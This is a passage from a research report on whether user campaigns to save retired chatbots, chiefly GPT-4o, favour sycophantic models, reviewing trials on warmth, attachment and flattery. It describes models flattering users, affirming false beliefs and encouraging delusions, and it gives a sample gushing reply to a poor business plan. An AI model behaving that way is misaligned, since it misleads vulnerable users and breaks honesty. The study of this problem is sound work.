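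These studies suggest that people notice flattery more easily when the praise is lavish, especially if the model also agrees with them. A factual error can also expose flattery, because the user may know better or be able to check. Comparison helps too. The users who complained in April 2025 remembered how the model had talked the week before and could read each other's screenshots, whereas most experiments show each participant a single model. Someone using a calm-sounding model for the first time to ask whether they treated their sister fairly has none of these clues.

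If this is right, pressure from users should favour models that agree without gushing. Removing the open praise removes what users complain about, but the agreement may survive because it looks like good judgement. This could help explain why the same public forced the withdrawal of the April update and then defended an earlier version that was still much more sycophantic than GPT-5.

### Liking a model and wanting it back

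Most of these experiments last a few minutes, but an attachment takes time to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and adjusted its internal activity as it processed text to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while the least was cold and formal.

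The researchers made five versions, at strengths from −1 to +1, and assigned 2,028 British adults to them at random. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and the other half discussed British politics.

On 100-point scales, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and found the cold ones more engaging. A company that tests its models on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will like a relationship-seeking one later.

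Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants said how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People with relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder, and the gap grew over the month. They also felt less understood by the model over time. By the end, they were more inclined than the others to seek AI companionship in future.

Sadness rose among people using every version, including the cold ones, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Announcing that a model is going away may itself increase attachment to it, whatever the model is like. Some of the feeling in a preservation campaign could therefore be a response to the loss that would have appeared for a blunter model too.

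To see whether wanting and liking came apart in individuals, Kirk and colleagues sorted people by the direction in which each had changed:

| | Liked the model more over time | Liked the model less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadder when conversations ended | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Less sad when conversations ended | 13.8% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and wanting moved together. The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less resemble people developing a dependency. Relationship-seeking versions produced this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used them. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, the increase was one in 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version. The method counts only the direction of change, so it groups people whose feelings barely moved with people who became badly dependent.

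In the trial, a month of using relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. Participants felt better straight after a conversation with a friendly version, but this effect shrank. The trial supports neither the fear that such models harm the average user nor the idea that people return because the model is good for them. Because its participants came from the general public, it provides little evidence about the disabled or isolated users who report the largest benefits from GPT-4o, or about people in crisis.

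The trial also can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy. On a standard test, Llama's sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. People may have grown attached to the friendly manner, the agreement that came with it, or both.

OpenAI's trial with MIT used GPT-4o itself, which makes it more relevant to this campaign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. People given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, they were slightly less emotionally dependent than the text users, by 0.11 on a five-point scale.

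The more engaging model produced less dependence in this trial, which seems to contradict the other one, but the comparison holds usage constant, and the engaging voice itself increased usage. If heavier use leads to dependence, adjusting for usage removes part of any harm the voice does. Kirk and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving everyone sessions of similar length, so their trial is better evidence of what an emotionally engaging manner does.

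Both trials suggest that strong attachment is unusual. After a week with GPT-4o, participants scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence, on a scale where 1 is the lowest score.

### From preference to protest

A preservation campaign doesn't need the average user's support. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection equal about eight per million of them, and the signatures on the largest petition equal about 30 per million. At either rate, we would expect the 3,534 people in the trials by Kirk and colleagues to include no campaigners. The experiments measure how ordinary users respond to flattery, so we have to infer how it affects the few who protest.

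Small changes in the average can matter a great deal at the extremes. Suppose that each person's attachment to a model follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average for an ordinary model, and that only people who score above 3 will campaign. The following numbers are invented, except that the shift of 0.3 matches the size of the preference in the live chat about real disputes:

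| Model | Average attachment | Spread | Users above the ordinary average | Campaigners per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.3 |
| Everyone likes it a little more | 0.3 | 1 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Divides opinion | 0 | 1.2 | 50% | 6.2 |
| Less popular and divides opinion | −0.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |

In the second row, a preference that looks mild in a laboratory more than doubles the number of campaigners, so a small average effect doesn't rule out the claim that campaigns favour sycophancy. In the last row, most users prefer the ordinary model, yet the other model has more than twice as many campaigners. An average preference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign, and we need to know how widely people's reactions vary.

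There is less published evidence on this variation than on averages. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people's attraction to sycophantic replies varied with demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, and found no significant differences. This favours the second row, where flattery moves everyone by a similar amount. The split reactions to praise in the self-driving car study favour the third and fourth rows. Neither study followed anyone long enough to see a strong attachment develop.

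The vocal minority can also oppose what users prefer on average, as it did over the April 2025 update. A model's campaigners and its critics may both be unusual, so we can't safely infer from ratings which group will be more vocal.

None of the trials of advice, opinion-matching or month-long use asked participants whether they would object to losing their model, or let them object. Some of their measures come close. Sun and Wang measured emotional trust partly by asking people whether they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot. Praise raised this trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person, but lowered it when agreement made the praise look insincere. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people how much they would pay, up to £30, for a month's access to a model.

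The closest measure comes from the end of the month-long trial, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so those who stayed gave up their own time. Forty-four percent stayed, and they reported much more sadness about the ending than those who left. People who had used the model for a month were twice as likely to stay as people who had talked to it once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

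Moderately relationship-seeking versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, and overall there was no significant difference between the friendly and the cold versions. If goodbyes measure the kind of attachment that leads people to campaign, this is evidence against a simple link between a model's warmth and people's efforts to save it. But politeness could explain many of the goodbyes, and people who say goodbye accept that the model is going, which those who petition a company for months refuse to do.

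Developers could use an A/B test to measure directly whether sycophancy makes users more likely to protest a model's withdrawal. They would give two groups versions that differ mainly in sycophancy, withdraw both, and count the complaints from each group. With millions of users, even a reaction as rare as campaigning would be detectable.

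## Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

In the month-long trial with Llama, the friendlier versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't show which trait people grew attached to. If developers can't make a model warm without making it sycophantic, a campaign to save a warm model favours sycophancy whatever the campaigners intend. But if the two traits can be separated, developers can give users the warmth they miss without the flattery.

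### Three replies to a poor business plan

Suppose a user wants to leave a job they hate and spend their savings on a coffee van. They expect to sell 40 cups a day, 22 days a month, at £3.50 each, which would bring in £3,080 a month. Ingredients would cost 80p a cup, or £704, so they expect a monthly income of £2,376. But they have forgotten rent for the pitch, fuel and insurance, which come to £1,900 a month and would reduce their income to £476.

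| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cold and candid | The plan omits rent, fuel and insurance. You would earn £476 a month, not £2,376. Do not resign on this basis. |
| Warm and candid | I can see why you want to get out of that job, and I'd like this to work for you. I'd be worried if you resigned now, though, because the plan leaves out rent, fuel and insurance. With those, you'd earn about £476 a month. You'd need to sell about 72 cups a day to earn what you're hoping for. Shall we work out whether your pitch could manage that? |
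| Warm and sycophantic | I love this! You've thought of everything, and £2,376 a month is an amazing start. Most people never find the courage to follow their dream. Trust yourself and go for it. |

The first two replies give the same correction and advice. The second also sympathises with the user's wish to leave, which is compatible with telling them that the forecast is wrong. The third approves of both the wish and the forecast.

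Cheng and colleagues used warm, candid replies in their experiments. Such replies are easy to write one at a time, but it is harder to show that a model trained to be warm will keep correcting users.

The third reply is also a common kind of flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise by language models overrated what the user had produced. A test that checks only whether a model agrees with false statements could miss a reply that called the plan brilliant without repeating its figures.

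### What developers say they want

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, two months before it released an update it had to withdraw for flattering users. The Decoder quotes the revised aim that the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among that edition's user-level defaults, which apply unless a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. The coffee van's owner could therefore ask for uncritical praise, but the model shouldn't infer from their hopeful tone that they want it.

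In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises that personalisation in its own products will never override rules above guidelines, the lowest level. If the rule on sycophancy has kept its level, a friendlier personality setting may change how ChatGPT mentions the £476 but shouldn't stop it doing so. OpenAI also admits there that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

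OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it optimises responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that does the user no good. In its safety tests, it counts emotional reliance as a problem when attachment to the model comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Neither policy rules out a friendly manner.

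Anthropic's rules are similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model. Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, and counts deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as a breach of honesty. Claude should also avoid sycophancy, and should not encourage heavy engagement or reliance on itself unless that is in the person's genuine interest.

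Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked it for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

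The warm, candid reply about the van would pass these criteria, because none of them concerns tone. The high rates on relationships and spirituality might mean that Claude gives way more easily on emotional subjects. They might also reflect how hard it is to define a frank answer about someone's faith.

OpenAI also trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). Their study tested whether developers can make a model warmer without changing anything else.

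### Training models to be warm

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer. Their published instructions required GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged, acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and write as if to a trusted friend.

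The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to adjust the weights of five models so that they would imitate the rewritten replies. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. After two passes through the replies, all five were much warmer, according to an automatic measure that the team checked against human ratings.

The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

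The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example in its summary of the study. Most models will confirm that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing an interesting response and explain how it could help.

The team then added a sentence to each question in which the user mentioned an emotion, their relationship to the model or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table gives the extra errors that warm models made compared with the originals:

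| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Many of GPT-4o's defenders wrote that it had comforted them when they were low, which is when a warm model was least accurate in this study.

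The result is stronger for accuracy than for sycophancy. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, and 11 points higher when the user expressed a false belief. So only about 4 of those 11 points come from extra agreement with the user, and the warm models would have made the other mistakes anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues put the increase in affirming false beliefs at about 40%, which is substantial, but warmth seems to have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

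The five models learned from replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer, which may also have affected the result. The researchers checked only 50 of these replies against the originals. If GPT-4o softened bad news in its rewrites, the models would have learned to do that along with the friendlier tone.

### Was the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the training examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether such damage could explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but controlling for length only reduced the gap in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

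As the most important check, the team trained models to be cold. They rewrote the replies in the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

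Cold training isn't a neutral comparison, however. Learning to answer directly might improve accuracy and so hide damage done by the fine-tuning itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the comparison that was missing. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the replies unchanged and once with warm versions. Averaged over the three models, the share of correct answers was:

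| Test | Original model | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on unchanged replies lowered scores on short factual tests as much as training on warm ones did, so warmth can't explain the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute most of it to the mismatch between those tests and the long, chatty conversations used in training.

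Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues also found general damage in their smallest model, and trained only the larger ones to be cold. In GPT-4o and the larger Llama, fine-tuning on the same conversations did little harm when the replies were cold, so the warm replies are the likelier cause. Neither team trained a large model on the unchanged replies, which would help settle the question.

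The second study is also weaker evidence about sycophancy than about accuracy. On its sycophancy test, the three original models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4–6% of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them worse. Even the evidence offered in defense of warmth shows that it can do harm. In a further experiment with training data closer to the tests, warm training lowered a score for honesty under pressure in all three models, by 9 to 23 points.

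### Can developers separate the traits?

Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by teaching models when to be warm. They assembled 4,803 examples and assigned a tone to each kind: direct for mathematics and logic, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for emotional support. This improved the honesty score in all three models compared with training on warm replies throughout. The non-sycophantic share rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama, and by less than two points in the other two.

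Even the best of these models was sycophantic more than 90% of the time. Changing the instructions helped somewhat more with Llama, but the best prompt still left it at 77% and GPT-4o mini at 89%. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers have to target sycophancy directly, because adjusting a model's tone won't remove it. This also implies that making a model colder won't remove it, which fits OpenAI's decision to give GPT-5 a separate training signal against sycophancy.

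Matching tone to subject reduces warmth where facts are at stake. A rule that assigns one tone to emotional subjects and another to numbers doesn't cover the coffee van's owner, who needs sympathy and arithmetic in the same reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real questions often mix these needs and that they assigned tones by dataset, not by question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but say it remains to be seen whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

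Other researchers have looked for the traits inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave models simple sums and factual claims, some of them wrong, and added praise such as "You are fantastic" to some of the replies. For each behaviour, they took the average activations for replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that didn't. This gives a direction that researchers can add to the model's activations to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it.

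One study found separate directions in models' internal activations for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. In the early stages of processing, the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By the middle stages, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Strengthening or weakening one behaviour in Qwen3-30B left the other two nearly unchanged.

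This is encouraging for developers, since it suggests they could suppress agreement with false claims without producing a model that disagrees for the sake of it. But the study separates two kinds of sycophancy, not warmth from sycophancy, and a line of praise before a sum is very different from sympathy. Training out one kind may also leave the other in place, according to the study, so a model could learn to correct the van owner's accounts and still call the plan brilliant.

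In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, strengthening a single "relationship-seeking" direction in Llama also made the model much more sycophantic. Neither team tried strengthening that direction while removing the one for sycophantic agreement. If the model then stayed friendly and corrected mistakes, warmth and sycophancy would be separable, at least in that model.

### Long conversations

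Ibrahim and colleagues tested single messages, and Shi and colleagues tested mostly short questions, whereas GPT-4o's defenders had often talked to it for months. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation they found also holds in SYCON-Bench, which tests conversations of several turns with implicit pressure to agree. That is the best evidence so far that the result extends beyond single questions, but it covers only agreement and praise, and the test conversations are far shorter than a relationship of months.

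It is harder for a model to stay candid throughout a long conversation than to be candid once. Suppose that a warm model gives way to 5% of a user's objections. It would look reliable in a test with one objection per conversation. But if each objection had the same independent chance of success, a user who objected 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting the model to give way at least once. The van's owner might say that their family also hates the idea, then that the van is their only source of hope. Once the model has approved of the plan, its later replies may build on that approval because it is now part of the conversation.

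In the clinical scenarios that Keeman and Keeman ran, GPT-4o's crisis detection declined as a lonely retiree came to depend on the model. This shows that a model can start well and get worse over a conversation, though it doesn't measure sycophancy. A convincing test of whether a model can be both warm and candid would have to follow the same user through many emotional conversations and check whether the model still corrected them.

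### What each answer would mean for a campaign

One argument that warmth and sycophancy go together is that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships, so the text that models learn from contains many examples of warmth accompanied by evasion. Ibrahim and colleagues add that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, which would strengthen the link during training. They found that warmth and sycophancy went together in five models from four developers, though the link was weaker when they only changed the models' instructions.

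But these findings describe what happens when developers add warmth and do nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making a model warm has this effect. The three replies about the coffee van, the separate directions in Vennemeyer and colleagues' models and the small gains from matching tone to subject all suggest that developers who work on both warmth and sycophancy can do better. The evidence suggests that the two are associated by default and that developers can weaken the association. It doesn't yet show that they can remove it in long, emotional conversations.

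The difference matters for the arithmetic of selection. Breeders who select animals for one trait often change another that goes with it. Let b be the number of points by which sycophancy rises for each extra point of warmth across a company's models, and S<sub>w</sub> the selection differential for warmth. If campaigners respond only to warmth, the selection differential for sycophancy is

S = b × S<sub>w</sub>

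If b is 0.5 and a campaign raises the average warmth of the models likely to stay by 1 point, their average sycophancy rises by 0.5, even if no campaigner wanted flattery. If a developer built equally warm successors but reduced b to 0.1, that extra point of warmth would add only 0.1 to their sycophancy. OpenAI attempted something like this when it used feedback from GPT-4o's users to develop GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

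For existing models, b is fixed, apart from what a system prompt can change. A company that restores an old model restores its sycophancy along with its warmth, so separating the two helps only with new models. Users who miss an old model's manner could accept a successor that has it, but those who miss a particular companion might not, like the user who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o.

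## Have users defended models that were not flattering?

If flattery makes people defend a model, sycophantic models should attract more defenders than candid ones with as many users. GPT-4o is only one case, so we have to compare it with other retired models, especially sycophantic ones that few people missed and candid ones that people wanted back.

### Five models retired on one day

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. GPT-4o's users responded with petitions, cancelled subscriptions and a vigil. None of the other four models drew a protest of that size, although there is no published count of complaints about them. OpenAI seems to have expected the difference, since it singled out GPT-4o in its notice as deserving "special context" and acknowledged that losing it would frustrate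 some users.

GPT-4.1 is the most useful of the four, because it seems to have validated vulnerable users about as readily as GPT-4o did. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and had each model continue the real conversation by replying to one of the user's messages. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

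GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each fed delusions in about 50% of their replies, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for GPT-5.4. They also behaved like a friend or lover more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. These percentages are more useful for comparing models than for describing ordinary use, because the conversations came from people who had already come to harm, and GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. The scoring method also agreed only moderately well with human raters (kappa 0.57).

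Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result by another method. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. For *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude play the user in more than a thousand long conversations. Every model except OpenAI's o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. The most extreme form, encouraging users who seemed delusional, was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models usually pushed back at first but gave way after a few turns. One simulated user, who was reading about coming off an antipsychotic drug, claimed a friend could make streetlights go out by walking under them. GPT-4.1 replied that it was honoured to witness the user's "moment of discovery".

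Bowman and colleagues work for a competitor of OpenAI, but they found the same fault in their own Claude Opus 4, so bias against OpenAI can't easily explain the result. They also warn that the scores depend on which scenarios the simulated users happened to raise, so only clear differences between models are informative.

GPT-4.1 seems to be a sycophantic model that few people fought for, so a readiness to validate users isn't enough to produce a campaign. GPT-5 fits the theory better. OpenAI's own tests found it much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and its retirement drew no comparable protest.

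But the five models differed in more than sycophancy. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default, while users had to pick GPT-4.1 or o4-mini from a menu. GPT-4o's defenders already had a hashtag and a petition, and they had won in August 2025. GPT-5's users were moving to the closely related GPT-5.2, whereas GPT-4o's users were moving to a family of models that many of them had avoided for six months. We also can't compare how many protested per user, because OpenAI published the share of users who chose GPT-4o each day but not the shares for the other four.

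### A candid model that came back

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, did well on Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. In the test, another company's model, Kimi-K2, plays an impressionable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades how safely the tested model responds, from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 scored 87, o3 just over 86, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 22.4. Paech called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer.

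GPT-5's first place is hard to trust because GPT-5 was also the judge. The result for o3 is more convincing because Bowman and colleagues, who used Claude as the judge, also found o3 the least sycophantic.

OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT along with GPT-4o in August 2025. Days after the protests began, it let paying subscribers bring back o3 and GPT-4.1 through a setting. Because OpenAI restored several models at about the same time, outsiders can't tell how much it was responding to complaints about o3 in particular. Still, public pressure that month helped o3, a candid model, as well as GPT-4o, a flattering one. In the invented example of models A to D, successful campaigns for the most and the least sycophantic model cancelled each other out, and restoring both o3 and GPT-4o would have had a similar effect.

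### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model at its release in March 2024, meaning that its behaviour best matched what Anthropic intended. The company praised the model's "authenticity, honesty, and emotional sensitivity", its playfulness and its habit of philosophical monologue. Companies tend to describe their own products favourably, so the claim of honesty needs independent evidence.

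Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, provide one. They wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and gave them to 14 models. Three of the 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged every reply, so GPT-4o helped to mark its own. Two of the six behaviours matter here:

- **Sycophancy** is even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's existing views.
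- **User retention** is an attempt to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It comes close to emotional engagement as this report defines it.

Claude 3 Opus was sycophantic in 1% of its replies, the lowest rate of the 14 models. GPT-4o's rate was 16%, slightly above the average of 13%. If the six categories were equal in size, each had 110 prompts, so Opus gave about one sycophantic reply and GPT-4o about 18. But both models scored 84% for user retention, against an average of 77%. Opus therefore offered friendship as often as GPT-4o but told people they were right much less often.

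This is the best evidence that users can grow devoted to a model that doesn't flatter them, but it has two limits. First, the sycophancy prompts are about users' opinions, while most excessive praise is about their work, so a model could gush over someone's poems and still score 1%. Second, Kran and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The version that users later defended came after the early 2025 updates and was probably more sycophantic.

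Anthropic made the choice itself, and users' affection was only one of its reasons. It had also interviewed Opus 3 about its retirement and wanted to act on the preferences the model expressed where doing so took few resources. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not promised the same for its other models.

The decision did favour certain traits, whatever the motive. The three Claude 3 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, scored 4%, 3% and 1% for sycophancy, and 77%, 54% and 84% for user retention. If Opus is the only one that stays available after retirement, the selection differential is about −1.7 points for sycophancy and +12 points for user retention. The sycophancy difference amounts to one or two replies and could easily be chance, but the retention difference is large enough to suggest that Anthropic kept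 the most emotionally engaging of the three.

### How companies treat a retiring model

The way a developer talks about a model can strengthen users' attachment to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports the objection that official documents about a model's wellbeing, or a newsletter in its name, reinforce the belief that chatbots are conscious, which vulnerable people are already prone to. If so, some of the affection for Opus 3 comes from how Anthropic treats it rather than from the model's manner.

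OpenAI treated GPT-4o very differently. In the demonstration that launched GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", then later deleted the post. Wu says such remarks helped shape the controversy. They may have made the campaign larger and angrier than the model's traits alone would have, but nobody has measured the effect.

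### Models that people missed for other reasons

Claude 3 Sonnet also had admirers, who held a mock funeral for it in San Francisco in August 2025, shortly after Anthropic retired it. It had scored only 3% for sycophancy, and its score for user retention was the second lowest of the 14 models. A mock funeral is partly a joke and partly a party, and it makes no demand of the company, so it is weaker evidence of devotion than a petition. But it shows that a model can have enthusiastic admirers without ranking high on either trait.

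Other users have valued competence. Many mourned GPT-4.5 for its writing when OpenAI retired it in June 2026, and subscribers objected to losing GPT-5.6 that November for similar reasons. Both protests were much smaller than the one for GPT-4o. Neither Kran and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4.5, so it is unclear whether people who admired its writing also enjoyed being flattered.

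### Replika and the loss of intimacy

Replika is an app where each user talks to a personal AI companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users protested that a partner they had known for months had turned cold overnight. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

These users were defending intimacy rather than praise, and they won back more of what they had lost than GPT-4o's defenders did. Luka also had a commercial reason to give way, since many of these users had paid for a subscription that included the feature. The case suggests that user pressure can favour emotional engagement even when nobody is arguing about sycophancy.

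However, the two traits are hard to separate in a companion. Wu cites a 2021 study in which Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users and found that they valued a companion they saw as accepting, understanding and non-judgmental. A companion that never judges will rarely tell users they are wrong. The same researchers followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually, through continued conversation.

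Not every loss of a companion leads to a campaign. After another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, Banks (2024) found that some users saw the event as the deletion of a program and others as the death of a person.

### The scores beside the campaigns

The table sets the scores from Kran and colleagues beside what happened to each model. A blank means that they didn't test it.

| Model | Sycophancy | User retention | Public reaction | Outcome |
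|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 84% | 23,930 signatures on the largest petition | Restored in August 2025, removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1% | 84% | Many admirers, no count | Retired in January 2026 but open to paying users |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3% | 54% | Mock funeral | Retired in July 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 95% | No comparable campaign | Replaced in ChatGPT in July 2024 |
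| GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 | | | Less than for GPT-4o | Removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | | | Mourned for its writing | Retired in June 2026 |
| Replika's erotic role-play | | | Widespread protest, no count | Restored in March 2023 for existing users |

Among the four models with sycophancy scores, higher scores did not go with stronger campaigns. The most sycophantic, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no notable defenders, and the least sycophantic got the best outcome. With so few models, one more case could reverse the pattern.

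The scores also come from the API, where a model runs without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory and can behave quite differently. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the harmful conversations they had collected, 35.5% of its replies were sycophantic, compared with 62.2% of the original replies. Some of that drop was inevitable because they had chosen conversations with bad original replies. They suggest that ChatGPT's extra context or a different model snapshot may explain the rest.

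The research assistants who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* saw a difference in the other direction. One described the API version of GPT-4o as showing "the most severe sycophancy I have seen so far on this project". Another found that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had calmed a simulated user so well that it seemed more like GPT-5. It may have been GPT-5, if the conversation took place after OpenAI began diverting emotional messages in September 2025. Each remark is about a single batch of conversations, so they can't show which version was worse overall.

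### How many people used the model, and for how long

More people may have missed GPT-4o simply because more people had used it. Wu calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 of the 641 days it was available there, longer than any model except the one ChatGPT launched with. It was popular from the start, before the updates that made it more flattering. By one outside estimate, ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o.

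The size of a campaign depends on how many people used the model as well as how strongly they felt about it. Suppose 20 million people use one model habitually and 24,000 of them sign a petition to keep it, while another model has 100,000 habitual users, of whom 300 sign. The first campaign is 80 times larger, but the second model's users are two and a half times as likely to join (30 per 10,000 against 12). A company that listens to the larger campaign will favour whichever model it made the default, whatever that model's traits.

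Long use may also deepen each person's bond. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder over the month about their conversations ending, even if they had the coldest version of the model. The model's behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 100 messages of conversation history, companion-like behaviour became about 6 percentage points more common, while sycophancy showed no clear change. A model may therefore become more intimate with a long-term user without becoming more flattering.

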